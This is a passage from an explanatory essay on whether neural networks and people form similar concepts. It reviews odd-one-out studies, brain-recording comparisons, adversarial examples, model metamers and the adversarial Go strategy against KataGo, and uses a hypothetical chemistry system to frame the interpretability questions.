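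Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. In the 2024 study, the vision networks that agreed most with language networks were CLIP models, which had learned from captioned images. Usama and Chang cite experiments by Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025) as showing that overlap between networks' training data and tasks makes their representations more alike. Huh and colleagues add that developers often aim to imitate human abilities, and that they favor designs that run well on available computer chips. Both practices could make networks more alike for reasons that have little to do with the world.

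*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the input data as well as the network, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain the agreement between them. Wikipedia images and captions favor agreement, because someone chose each image to illustrate something that people write about. Two networks might agree about those images but disagree about a thousand unlabeled X-ray spectra.

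Shared human data could also explain why networks agree more about neighbors than about distances. Captions and labels often put two things in the same category, such as "dog," but rarely indicate how different a dog is from a truck. Repeating the comparison with networks trained on instrument readings could test this. If those networks agreed on neighbors about as well, human labels would be an unlikely cause.

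Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that agreement between networks doesn't establish what their representations are about. This objection would apply even to networks trained without human data. Following an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, they consider a state inside a network that usually occurs when there is a dog, but also occurs when there is a horse in bad light. Its correlation with things in the world doesn't settle whether it means "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light," and two networks could both have this state and agree perfectly without settling it either. Landau and Keren think the evidence fits the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They say researchers would have to study how a network uses a state to find out what it represents.

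Suppose two chemistry networks learn from the same laboratory's records, in which every strong acid came from one supplier. Both may develop an internal value that is high for any compound containing that supplier's usual impurity, including these acids. A similarity score would show that the networks agree. A chemist who labeled the value "acidity" would be right about every compound in the records but wrong about a strong acid from another supplier that lacked the impurity.

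## Comparisons of networks with people and brains

Two networks that group compounds the same way are of little use to the chemists if chemists group them differently. Comparing a network with a person is harder than comparing two networks, because researchers can't read a person's representation of an oak directly. They have to infer it from the person's choices or from recordings of brain activity.

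### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least similar to the other two. Nobody tells the participant which kind of similarity counts, so the third object can affect how they compare the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine.

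Most studies of this kind use the 1,854 objects in *THINGS*, a database of photographs. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible groups of three. About 12,340 online workers judged 4.7 million of these groups, or 0.44 percent, and a statistical model predicts the judgments for the rest.

The model gives each object *i* a list of numbers *x*ᵢ, and each position in the list is a dimension. The probability that object *i* is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

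*P*(*i* is odd) = exp(*x*ⱼ · *x*ₖ) / [exp(*x*ⱼ · *x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)]

Here is an invented example with three dimensions.

| Object | Food | Vehicle | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Pear | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The inner product is 2.25 for the apple and the pear, 1 for the apple and the fire engine, and 0 for the pear and the fire engine. The model therefore predicts that people will pick the fire engine as the odd one out 72 percent of the time and the pear 21 percent of the time. If the apple and the fire engine each had a 2 for red instead of a 1, the model would predict that they pick the pear 84 percent of the time.

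The computer starts with a random list of numbers for each object and adjusts the lists until the observed choices become likely. No number may be negative, and a penalty pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the objects with the highest values on each dimension and give the dimension a name, such as "food-related."

Rotating the lists can blend concepts, like the gear's speed and temperature, without changing any inner product. The restrictions rule out most of these blends because a rotation usually creates negative numbers or fills in zeros. But they would also favor separate dimensions in data that had none, so neat dimensions are weak evidence that natural abstractions are discrete. Finding the same dimensions repeatedly from different random starts is stronger evidence.

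The choice of objects limits what these studies can show. According to *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, the *THINGS* objects are named by concrete, picturable nouns in American English. The studies can therefore reveal a resemblance only on ordinary inputs, for concepts that people already have, but a restricted system's most valuable concepts might have no name in any language.

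### A vision network that sorts by looks

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to VGG-16, an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They used 13 photographs of each object. For each of 20 million groups of three photographs, they took the network's chosen pair to be the two whose representations had the largest inner product. The procedure yielded 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, and most were stable over 32 runs.

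The similarities between objects in one set of dimensions had a correlation of 0.55 with those in the other, so each set of similarities accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in the other. The best-matched dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation declined gradually over the rest.

Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly about what things mean or how they look. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning. The network relied much more on looks, such as "round" or "green," or on mixtures of looks and meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias, but it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captioned images.

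Mahner and colleagues also tested the names they had given the network's dimensions in three ways. They marked the parts of each photograph that raised a dimension's value, generated new images to push the value as high as possible, and altered colors, shapes and backgrounds to see whether the value changed as expected. All three tests largely supported the names, but a direct comparison with people did not. Animals consistently scored high on the human "animal" dimension, while the network's closest counterpart gave some animals very low values and gave high values to non-animals such as cages and wire mesh.

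The chemists could therefore mislabel a dimension as "acidity" even after testing it on altered compounds. The label could be wrong even if the network's choices matched people's, because in a sizable share of cases people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

### Language models without the color red

Language models do better than VGG-16 on meaning, perhaps because people's writing contains so much of it. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked two models the same 4.7 million questions. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Both models are now several generations old.

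Du and colleagues extracted 66 dimensions from each model and compared them with 66 from people. For ChatGPT-3.5, 31 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with some human dimension. For Gemini, which was given images of the objects, 42 did. A correlation of 0.4 is a loose standard for a match, since it accounts for only 16 percent of the variation.

People had separate dimensions for white, red and black, but neither model did. The models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and frozen treats, while people seemed to use broader ones such as "food-related". The models also relied on fewer dimensions for each object. An object's top 3 to 8 dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of ChatGPT-3.5's predictable choices, compared with 7 to 13 for people.

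The study reports that these dimensions predicted 56.7 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's choices, 63.4 percent of Gemini's and 64.1 percent of people's, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Each figure measures how well a set of dimensions predicts new choices by the model or group of people it came from, not how closely the models agree with people.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for about 4,400 word concepts. Language models matched human ratings closely on features that don't involve the senses or the body, but poorly on those that do. A chemistry system trained on spectra would have neither human senses nor human descriptions of what they detect, so it might have an excellent concept of a molecule's shape but no concept of "pungent" or "sticky."

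More capable models don't always agree better with people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 such judgments from each of 77 language models and reports that similarity to people doesn't always match scores on standard tests. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), models that turn images and text into lists of numbers agreed with people on 58.5 to 63.5 percent of comparisons between images, and on 51.5 to 56.1 percent of comparisons between an image and a text. Agreement was lowest for text alone. There were only 100 comparisons between images, so each figure for them could be off by about 10 points.

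Commercial systems also have trouble with things that lack names. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems were excellent at recognizing objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines.

### Where agreement is good and where it fails

A network can agree with people that two spaniels are similar but disagree about whether a spaniel is more like a trout or a sofa. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested fine and broad similarity separately. They collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of image groups: those from broadly different categories, those from within one category, and those that test where one category ends and another begins.

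The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the majority of people. Guessing would give 33 percent. The last column covers networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained further to imitate human judgments.

| Kind of group | Original networks | One person against the others | Networks after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57 | 62 | 66–69 |
| Within one category | 46–58, and one at 63 | 66 | 59–63 |
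| Boundary between categories | Mostly 82–94, with one at 70 | 89 | Up to 93 |

Networks agree well with people at the boundaries between categories, where many networks match the majority's answer about as often as a typical person does. A network can score higher than a person because any one person's answers vary more than the majority's, and a network that always gave the majority's answer would score 100 percent.

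Agreement is worst for broad categories. The network at 36 percent, a standard image classifier called ViT-B, barely did better than guessing. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, because they shared textures, colors or backgrounds. Muttenthaler and colleagues emphasize this failure and describe the networks as good at local similarity. But in their results, most networks were also 8 to 20 points below the human level for choices within one category.

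The pattern also fits the explanation that networks agree because people labeled their data, since labels show which animals count as lizards but not how similar a lizard is to a fish. But labels can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2, which learns without them, reached only 57 percent on broad categories, below people. Two more recent general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better.

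The further training fixed most of this. Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one network to match human choices on the *THINGS* objects. They then used it to generate many simulated human judgments and trained the other networks on those. The retrained networks grouped lizards with other animals. They also became better at ordinary tasks, such as recognizing categories from a single labeled example of each, where accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases.

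The human arrangement helps with tasks it wasn't designed for, but people also wrote the categories for those tasks, which include pets, flowers and birds. An arrangement closer to the human one should therefore help whether or not it reflects natural structure, so the improvement is limited support for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A better test would be whether human judgments improve a network's predictions of something nobody labeled, such as melting points.

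Developers of a restricted system can't use this remedy, because the simulated judgments come from a human model. Without the remedy, the system would probably be easiest to interpret when it separates one familiar kind of compound from another, and hardest when it generalizes across broad classes, where chemists could learn the most from it.

### Recordings of the brain

Choices reveal only the end of the process. To compare earlier stages, researchers show people and networks the same images and record the brain's response. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Magnetoencephalography, or MEG, measures magnetic fields outside the head. It locates brain activity much less precisely than functional MRI but times it much more precisely.

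The usual comparison is a linear fit. If a network represents an image by the numbers *x*₁ to *x*_d, the predicted response of a voxel is

*ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d.

Researchers fit the weights *w* separately for each voxel, using some of the images. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on the remaining images.

Earlier studies compared existing networks that differed in size, design and training data all at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a single design, DINOv3, which learns from images without labels. They compared these networks with MRI recordings from eight people who had each seen about 10,000 scenes, and with MEG recordings from four people.

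Training raised the largest network's average score from 0.03 to 0.09, and the network gained half of its final score in the first 2 percent of training. Brain areas that handle simple visual features matched early, and prefrontal areas matched only after far more training.

Network size mattered less. Four networks with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107. The larger networks scored higher, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts, but a fiftyfold increase in size raised the score by only about 11%, mostly in higher areas of the brain.

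The type of training image was the factor most relevant to the problem of restricted systems. Raugel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical networks on 10 million images each. One learned from photographs of the kind people post online, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three grew more similar to the brain during training, but the network trained on the photographs ended up closest, even in the first visual area of the cortex.

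A network that has never seen a street or a face still picks up some of what the brain uses. Raugel and colleagues attribute this to simple statistics, such as those of edges and textures, that all kinds of images share. A chemistry system's concepts might similarly overlap in part with people's. But the volunteers looked at everyday scenes, which put the networks trained on cells and satellite images at a disadvantage. A fairer test would record biologists' brain activity while they looked at cells.

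The results cover one family of networks, and the scores are low. The best voxel reached only 0.45, although noise in brain recordings limits how high any score can go.

For language, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 MRI studies from 2023 to 2025. They reasoned that if networks and brains both approach the same model of reality, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains. They therefore expected networks to match brains more closely if they were larger, trained on more tasks, or trained on several kinds of data.

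The third prediction had the strongest support. Networks trained on images and text together, or on video and sound, usually matched the brain better than networks trained on one kind of data, though not in every brain region. The evidence on tasks was mixed. One study of 25 models found that training them to follow many kinds of instructions improved the match by 6 percent on average, but another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

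Several studies found that larger language models predict brain activity better. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, so as to count only what training added, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly a child's exposure to language, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the Platonic hypothesis, though not uniformly. That seems generous for the effect of size, since Lin and colleagues used the most careful control.

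### How a linear fit can mislead

Researchers used a linear fit in 22 of the 25 studies, so its weaknesses affect most of the evidence. The fit assigns a separate weight to each number in the network's representation. Suppose a network represents each image by 1,000 numbers, one of which tracks brightness, and a voxel responds only to brightness. The fit can get a perfect score by using only the brightness number, even if the other 999 represent things the brain ignores.

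A linear fit also undoes blends, so a network that stored only blends of the gear's speed and temperature would match an engineer's brain as well as one that stored speed separately. The chemists have no brain data to fit the numbers to, so they would find the network that stored speed separately far easier to read.

Wide networks have an advantage here, as they do with CKA, because some combination of a few thousand random features will track whatever a voxel responds to. Even before training, DINOv3 reached a third of its final score.

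Finally, a fit can succeed because of coincidences in the images, such as grass in most photographs of animals, much as the supplier's impurity could be mistaken for acidity.

Other researchers have found these problems in practice. In a study of neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the primate brain, *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that linear fits barely distinguished between networks, while a measure of how few network units each neuron depended on separated them much more clearly. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) cites evidence that two networks can predict the brain equally well with differently structured representations, and that some dimensions that help a network predict brain activity can't be recovered from that activity. Fitting in both directions would expose the network with 999 irrelevant numbers, because the voxels would not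 predict them.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) concludes that high scores for predicting brain activity may not be enough to show that a network resembles the brain. As networks grow, they might get better at predicting brain activity while working less like a brain. If so, a rising score would be weak evidence that people could understand the network.

### How far people agree with one another

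All of these comparisons treat people as a single standard, but their participants were mostly English speakers who did online work or volunteered at a laboratory. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human representations may vary between individuals and cultures. If people's concepts depended heavily on where they grew up, it would be unclear whose concepts a machine should share.

Color is the best-measured case. In the World Color Survey, which began in the 1970s, field linguists showed 330 colored chips to speakers of 110 unwritten languages, usually about 25 per language. They asked the speakers to name every chip and to pick the best example of each color word. Some languages had only about three basic color words, compared with eleven in English. Yet Regier, Kay and Cook (2005) found that the best examples clustered around the colors that English speakers consider the best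 black, white, red, yellow, green and blue.

The borders between colors vary more across languages. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000) studied the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, who have five basic color words. English speakers are better at telling two colors apart from memory when one is blue and the other green. Berinmo speakers showed this advantage at the border between two of their own color words, *nol* and *wor*, but not at the border between blue and green.

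Both perception and need seem to shape color categories. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007) shifted each language's color categories around the circle of hues. For most languages, the real categories grouped similar colors together better than the shifted ones did, based on a standard map of how different colors look from one another to the human eye. This suggests that human vision favors certain borders. Gibson and colleagues (2017) found that speakers of all the surveyed languages can communicate warm colors more precisely than cool ones. They attributed this to need, since the objects that people pick out in photographs tend to be warm and the backgrounds cool.

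Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) described color naming as a compression problem, in which a language trades off the complexity of its vocabulary against how precisely a listener can recover the color. The languages they studied came close to the best possible trade-off, though at different points along it. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this of compact summaries. But the calculation measures precision by human vision. The spectrum itself has no gap between green and blue, so a machine with a spectrometer would have no basis for putting a border there.

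Living things do fall into separate groups, because most animals breed only with their own kind. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that people in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished there. They had no training in zoology, and Mayr had not grown up among their birds. This agreement is much closer to what the hypothesis predicts, since it doesn't depend on a shared language or way of life.

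Need still affects which distinctions people name. Eugene Hunn found that Tzeltal speakers in southern Mexico used a single word for nearly all adult butterflies and moths, but distinguished more than a dozen kinds of caterpillar, some of which they ate and some of which damaged their crops. A biologist could easily explain the missing distinctions to them. Similarly, a missing dimension in the *THINGS* studies doesn't show that people or models can't perceive the difference.

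People also group the same species differently depending on their needs. Medin and colleagues (1997) asked tree experts in the United States to sort trees into groups. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers both sorted mostly by biological features, though they weighted those features differently. Landscapers sorted by use. But when landscapers judged which trees would probably share a property such as a disease, they didn't rely on those groups.

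An odd-one-out study of chemists might go wrong for this reason. A chemist asked which of three solvents is least like the others might think of price, smell or fire risk, and a system trained on spectra would seem to disagree with her. If she were asked which two would dissolve the same salt, she would think of polarity, and the system might agree.

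## Inputs chosen to separate machine concepts from human ones

Suppose the chemists check the system's ratings of 1,000 randomly chosen catalysts against their own measurements, and every rating is right. The system's concept of a good catalyst could still be wrong in rare cases. If it overrates one compound in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 compounds has about a 90 percent chance of missing the error.

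The error does more damage once the chemists use the system to search, because choosing the highest-scoring candidates also selects the poor ones it has overrated. Suppose that 50 of a million candidates are excellent, and the system gives all 50 its top score. It also gives that score to one in 10,000 of the poor candidates, or about 100. Two-thirds of its recommendations are then poor, although it scores 99.99 percent of the candidates correctly.

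Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) draw a similar distinction for image networks in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. A fixed set of test images can show that a network and people agree in most cases, but only an active search for exceptions can show whether they agree in all of them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspect that labeled photographs teach a network a rule that largely matches the human one but isn't identical to it. The similarity judgments and brain recordings can't rule this out, because the photographs they used weren't chosen to cause disagreement.

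### Patterns that people overlook

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that a slight change to a photograph can make a network misclassify it even though people see no difference. After such a change, a network may confidently label a photograph of an elephant as a clock.

Slight changes to an image can have large effects on a network's output because an image contains so many numbers. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Researchers often allow each number to change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 percent. Suppose a network adds up all 3,072 numbers, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. If every number moves 8 steps in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 24,576. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 440. So a network can keep the same answer under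 random noise and still change it after a chosen alteration of the same size.

Many researchers treated these failures as accidents of high dimensions or limited data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were using real patterns. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Let the label *y* be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

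*E*[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0.

It is robust if this remains true after the most damaging alteration δ that the rules allow:

*E*[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful, whether or not it is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether useful but fragile features exist. They altered photographs slightly until an ordinary network put each one in a different category, then relabeled each photograph with that category. To a person, the collection looks mislabeled throughout, with dogs under "cat" and ships under "frog." The researchers trained new networks on this collection and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

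| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on part of ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, new labels assigned by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. If a fixed rule assigns the labels, every dog might be labeled "cat." A network that learned from the visible dogs would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The 43.7 percent accuracy must therefore come from patterns that the alterations introduced and people overlooked. With random labels, the visible content is almost useless, although Gabriel Goh showed that it still adds some accuracy.

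The patterns also carry over between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on images they had altered to mislead a sixth network. The designs that learned more from these images were also misled more often by the sixth network's alterations. The networks appear to have converged on the same patterns, which people don't use. This supports Wentworth's claim that different learners arrive at the same summaries, but counts against his claim that those are the summaries people use.

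Ilyas and colleagues point out that, to a network, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. They conclude that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, no explanation of its choices can both make sense to people and be faithful to the network. They propose building human assumptions into training. Their experiments build in only the assumption that tiny changes to an input don't matter, which contains far less information about people than a model of their judgments would.

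*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that networks that learned without fragile features resisted alterations better but classified ordinary images less accurately. It is therefore fair to ask whether a network that uses such features is making a mistake. A chemist might be glad to learn of a faint regularity in spectra that predicts which compounds are toxic, but less glad if the spectrometer had produced it.

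A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that learners should drop fragile patterns, since many of them may disappear when someone blurs the photograph or views it from across a room. But the network receives every training image up close and in focus, so nothing in its training favors dropping them. The same would be true of a system that learns from clean laboratory data.

Some alterations succeed without using a shared pattern. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that mislead one network but not others, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one network. Only alterations that use patterns in the data are evidence of a nonhuman concept that machines share.

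### How much the alterations sway people

People also respond to the adversarial patterns that mislead networks, but very weakly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit. For example, one copy of an omelet photograph might be altered to push networks toward "cat" and the other toward "truck." Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

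When no color value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy that the networks favored in 52 percent of trials, and a network that wasn't used to make the alterations chose it in 85.3 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the effect was about 2 points for people and 35 for the network. Larger alterations had a somewhat larger effect on people.

Previous studies disagreed about how much people and networks share. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often predict which label a machine would give, even for pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was weak and near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing both copies of one photograph and changing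 only the question.

The same image alterations may sway both people and networks because both respond to subtle statistics of natural images. Alterations from two quite different network designs swayed people, so a resemblance between one design and the brain is an unlikely cause. People were more sensitive to alterations from the design that relies more on shape, and those alterations tended to follow edges in the photograph. This suggests that the fragile patterns aren't completely foreign to human vision. But a person couldn't use a concept that they detect only 2 points better than chance.

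### Images that a network treats as equivalent

An altered image shows that a network responds to something people ignore. Researchers can also look for the reverse. A screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light. This mixture is physically different from the yellow light of a sodium lamp, but the eye responds to both in the same way. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built metamers for networks. They recorded the numbers that a photograph produces at one stage of a network, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same numbers. Later stages receive only those numbers, so the network gives both images the same label. If the network discards only what people discard when they recognize an object, people should recognize the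 new image too.

Participants sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognized metamers from early stages, which look much like the original photographs. Recognition fell for metamers from later stages, and at the last stages it was near chance for all ten vision networks in the main experiments. Many of these images looked like noise. The result was the same for networks trained to identify spoken words, vision networks trained without labels, and networks trained in ways that made them rely less on texture, so labels and a preference for texture can't be the main cause.

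Other networks also mostly failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard network. Across 219 network stages, the metamers that people recognized were largely the ones that other networks recognized. Much of what a network discards is therefore specific to that network. Fragile patterns, in contrast, often carry over between networks, so networks may share more of what they respond to than of what they discard.

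This result is more favorable to the natural abstraction hypothesis than it first appears, because a quirk that belongs to only one network isn't a concept that machines in general prefer to the human one. Developers might filter out such quirks by comparing several networks and keeping only what they share. But that wouldn't remove the fragile patterns, because the networks share those too.

When Feather and colleagues trained the networks on altered images with the correct labels, people and other networks recognized the metamers much more often. Training with random changes of the same size didn't help. Still, people recognized late-stage metamers less often than natural images in every network tested. Among 25 networks trained to resist alterations, those that resisted them better did not have significantly more recognizable metamers, so tests of resistance and tests of metamer recognition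 measure different failures.

People's ability to recognize a network's metamers also did not track the network's scores for predicting brain activity. Several networks that ranked near the top on such a score had metamers that looked like noise to people, which illustrates the weakness of the linear fit.

People might also have private metamers, but nobody can check without reading a brain in as much detail as a network. Feather and colleagues doubt that such metamers are unavoidable, because changes to training and design removed many of them from the networks. They also note that passing the test proves little, because a network that copied its input unchanged would have metamers identical to the original images and would pass.

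### Go programs and encircling groups

People decide what counts as a cat in a photograph, so a network's disagreement with them doesn't show that its concept is worse. In the board game Go, the rules determine when a group of stones is captured. Two players take turns placing stones, and a group comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it.

KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, misjudges large groups that form a ring. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above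 99 percent, and it often drops only one move before the capture.

One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without help from a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot and beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. People have since beaten several other strong programs the same way. More calculation helped KataGo only partly, as it still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it searched 10 million steps per move.

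Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differ by a single stone, so that the ring is closed on one and open on the other. The activations were very similar up to one late layer, where they diverged strongly in a few places. Training KataGo on ring positions changed its activations in those same places. This suggests where the misjudgment arises, but doesn't explain it.

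In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three repairs. The table gives the share of games the repaired program still lost to opponents trained against it. Programs that search more steps play better.

| Repair | Search steps per move | Games lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer opponents | 65,536 | 42 |
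| The same nine rounds, against a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81 |
| The same nine rounds, against that separate opponent | 4,096 | 4 |
| Replacing the network with a different design | 65,536 | 78 |

Each repair helped somewhat. After the extra training, KataGo beat the original opponent every time, and new opponents took more computation to train. But the opponents kept finding other versions of the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. One opponent also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for no reason.

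To a human player, the versions of the ring differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend. A program that had learned the general concept would have handled them all, but the repaired programs seem to have learned particular cases.

The third repair tested an explanation from KataGo's developer. The original network builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, so it may have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that breaks down for large groups. The replacement network can compare distant parts of the board directly, but it failed too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is the training, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and may never meet a player who would punish the mistake.

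The translation theorem doesn't apply here, because KataGo predicts better than people on most boards and much worse on these. Go had seemed a favorable case for shared concepts, since it is a small, fixed world with exact rules, and a program and a person see the same board. The ring does get captured, so KataGo's evaluation of it is an error rather than a superior concept that people have yet to understand.

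### Training on several resolutions

The best-known evidence that such gaps can close comes from Fort and Lakshminarayanan. They noted that a network trains on single sharp images, while people see an object as a stream of views from different distances and with different amounts of blur. So they gave their network each image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with small random shifts and noise, and the network had to label all the copies together.

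They also found that when an image of a dog is altered so that a network's final layer labels it a car, the middle layers still mostly register a dog. The more human-like concept was still in the network but the output didn't use it, so they combined the predictions of many layers in a way that keeps any one layer from dominating.

They reported that the network classified 72 percent of altered CIFAR-10 images correctly, without training on altered images. The alterations that did fool it often made sense to people. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes one that turns a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. The post presents this as evidence that human-like visual concepts depend on a network having to interpret images at several scales.

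The method proved much less robust when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained networks with the published code and tested them with a stronger search for alterations. Accuracy on altered images fell from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 48 to 14 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The method's randomness and its way of combining layers had made successful alterations hard to find without making them rare. An earlier version of this evaluation mistakenly allowed alterations ten times too large. Fort found the error, and the 11 and 14 percent figures come from the corrected version, which tested 100 images from each collection.

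Only some of the alterations that Zhang and colleagues found are clearly interpretable, including one that turns a cat into a dog. Others look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a network whose alterations typically make sense to people will also resist alteration. This network is a counterexample, and Zhang and colleagues mention an older one.

A second problem is that the readable images may come as much from the search method as from the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got recognizable pictures from ordinary networks, without the special training, by building the changes out of pieces at several resolutions. Such a search excludes most noise-like changes from the start. Similarly, when Feather and colleagues required metamers to be smooth, people recognized more of them, but the researchers imposed that requirement, not the network. These results suggest that networks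 contain some human-like structure at coarse scales, but they don't show that a network's concept has the same boundaries as the human one.

The idea is still worth testing on a restricted system because it needs no information about people. Developers could train the chemistry system on readings of the same samples from both coarse and precise instruments, so that the system gains little from learning patterns that only one instrument detects.

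### Immature learners or narrow concepts

These failures may mean that current networks are immature and will develop human-like concepts as they improve. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which networks were less affected by altered images after training on more images or on several tasks at once. This fits the argument that a learner with many tasks has fewer ways to succeed at all of them. It also fits Wentworth's expectation that learners share concepts only if they have fairly general abilities, which a classifier of small photographs doesn't have.

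The other interpretation is that a learner's concepts hold only within the conditions of its training, and that getting better within those conditions doesn't make the concepts hold more widely. The Go result supports this most directly, since KataGo was already far better than people when researchers found the weakness. Fragile patterns support it too, because they improve accuracy on ordinary images, and training for that accuracy therefore favors keeping them.

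The evidence on size is mixed. Five of the networks that Feather and colleagues tested had been trained on much larger image collections, but people still couldn't recognize their late-stage metamers. More data generally helps networks with unusual images such as silhouettes and line drawings, yet the networks that handled these better didn't have more recognizable metamers. Larger networks may therefore improve on unusual images without producing metamers that people can recognize. These experiments used networks from 2023 or earlier, so they can't show whether the same is true of the far larger systems built since.

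The second interpretation better fits the systems tested so far. Changing what training penalized brought machine concepts closer to human ones than scaling alone did, but a gap remained. This is consistent with the view that convergence depends on circumstances, but it doesn't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a learner that had to handle every kind of image or opponent might still arrive at the human concept or a better one.

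The chemists can meanwhile search for exceptions themselves. If the system has a number that seems to track acidity, a program can look for compounds where that number and the chemists' own estimate disagree most. The chemists then make and measure those compounds, and the measurements settle the disagreement as the rules do in Go. A few such compounds would be a better test of the label "acidity" than thousands of ordinary ones. If the number turns out to be wrong, retraining the system on those compounds may fix only those cases, as it did with KataGo's rings, and the chemists would have to search again.

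## Systems trained without human examples

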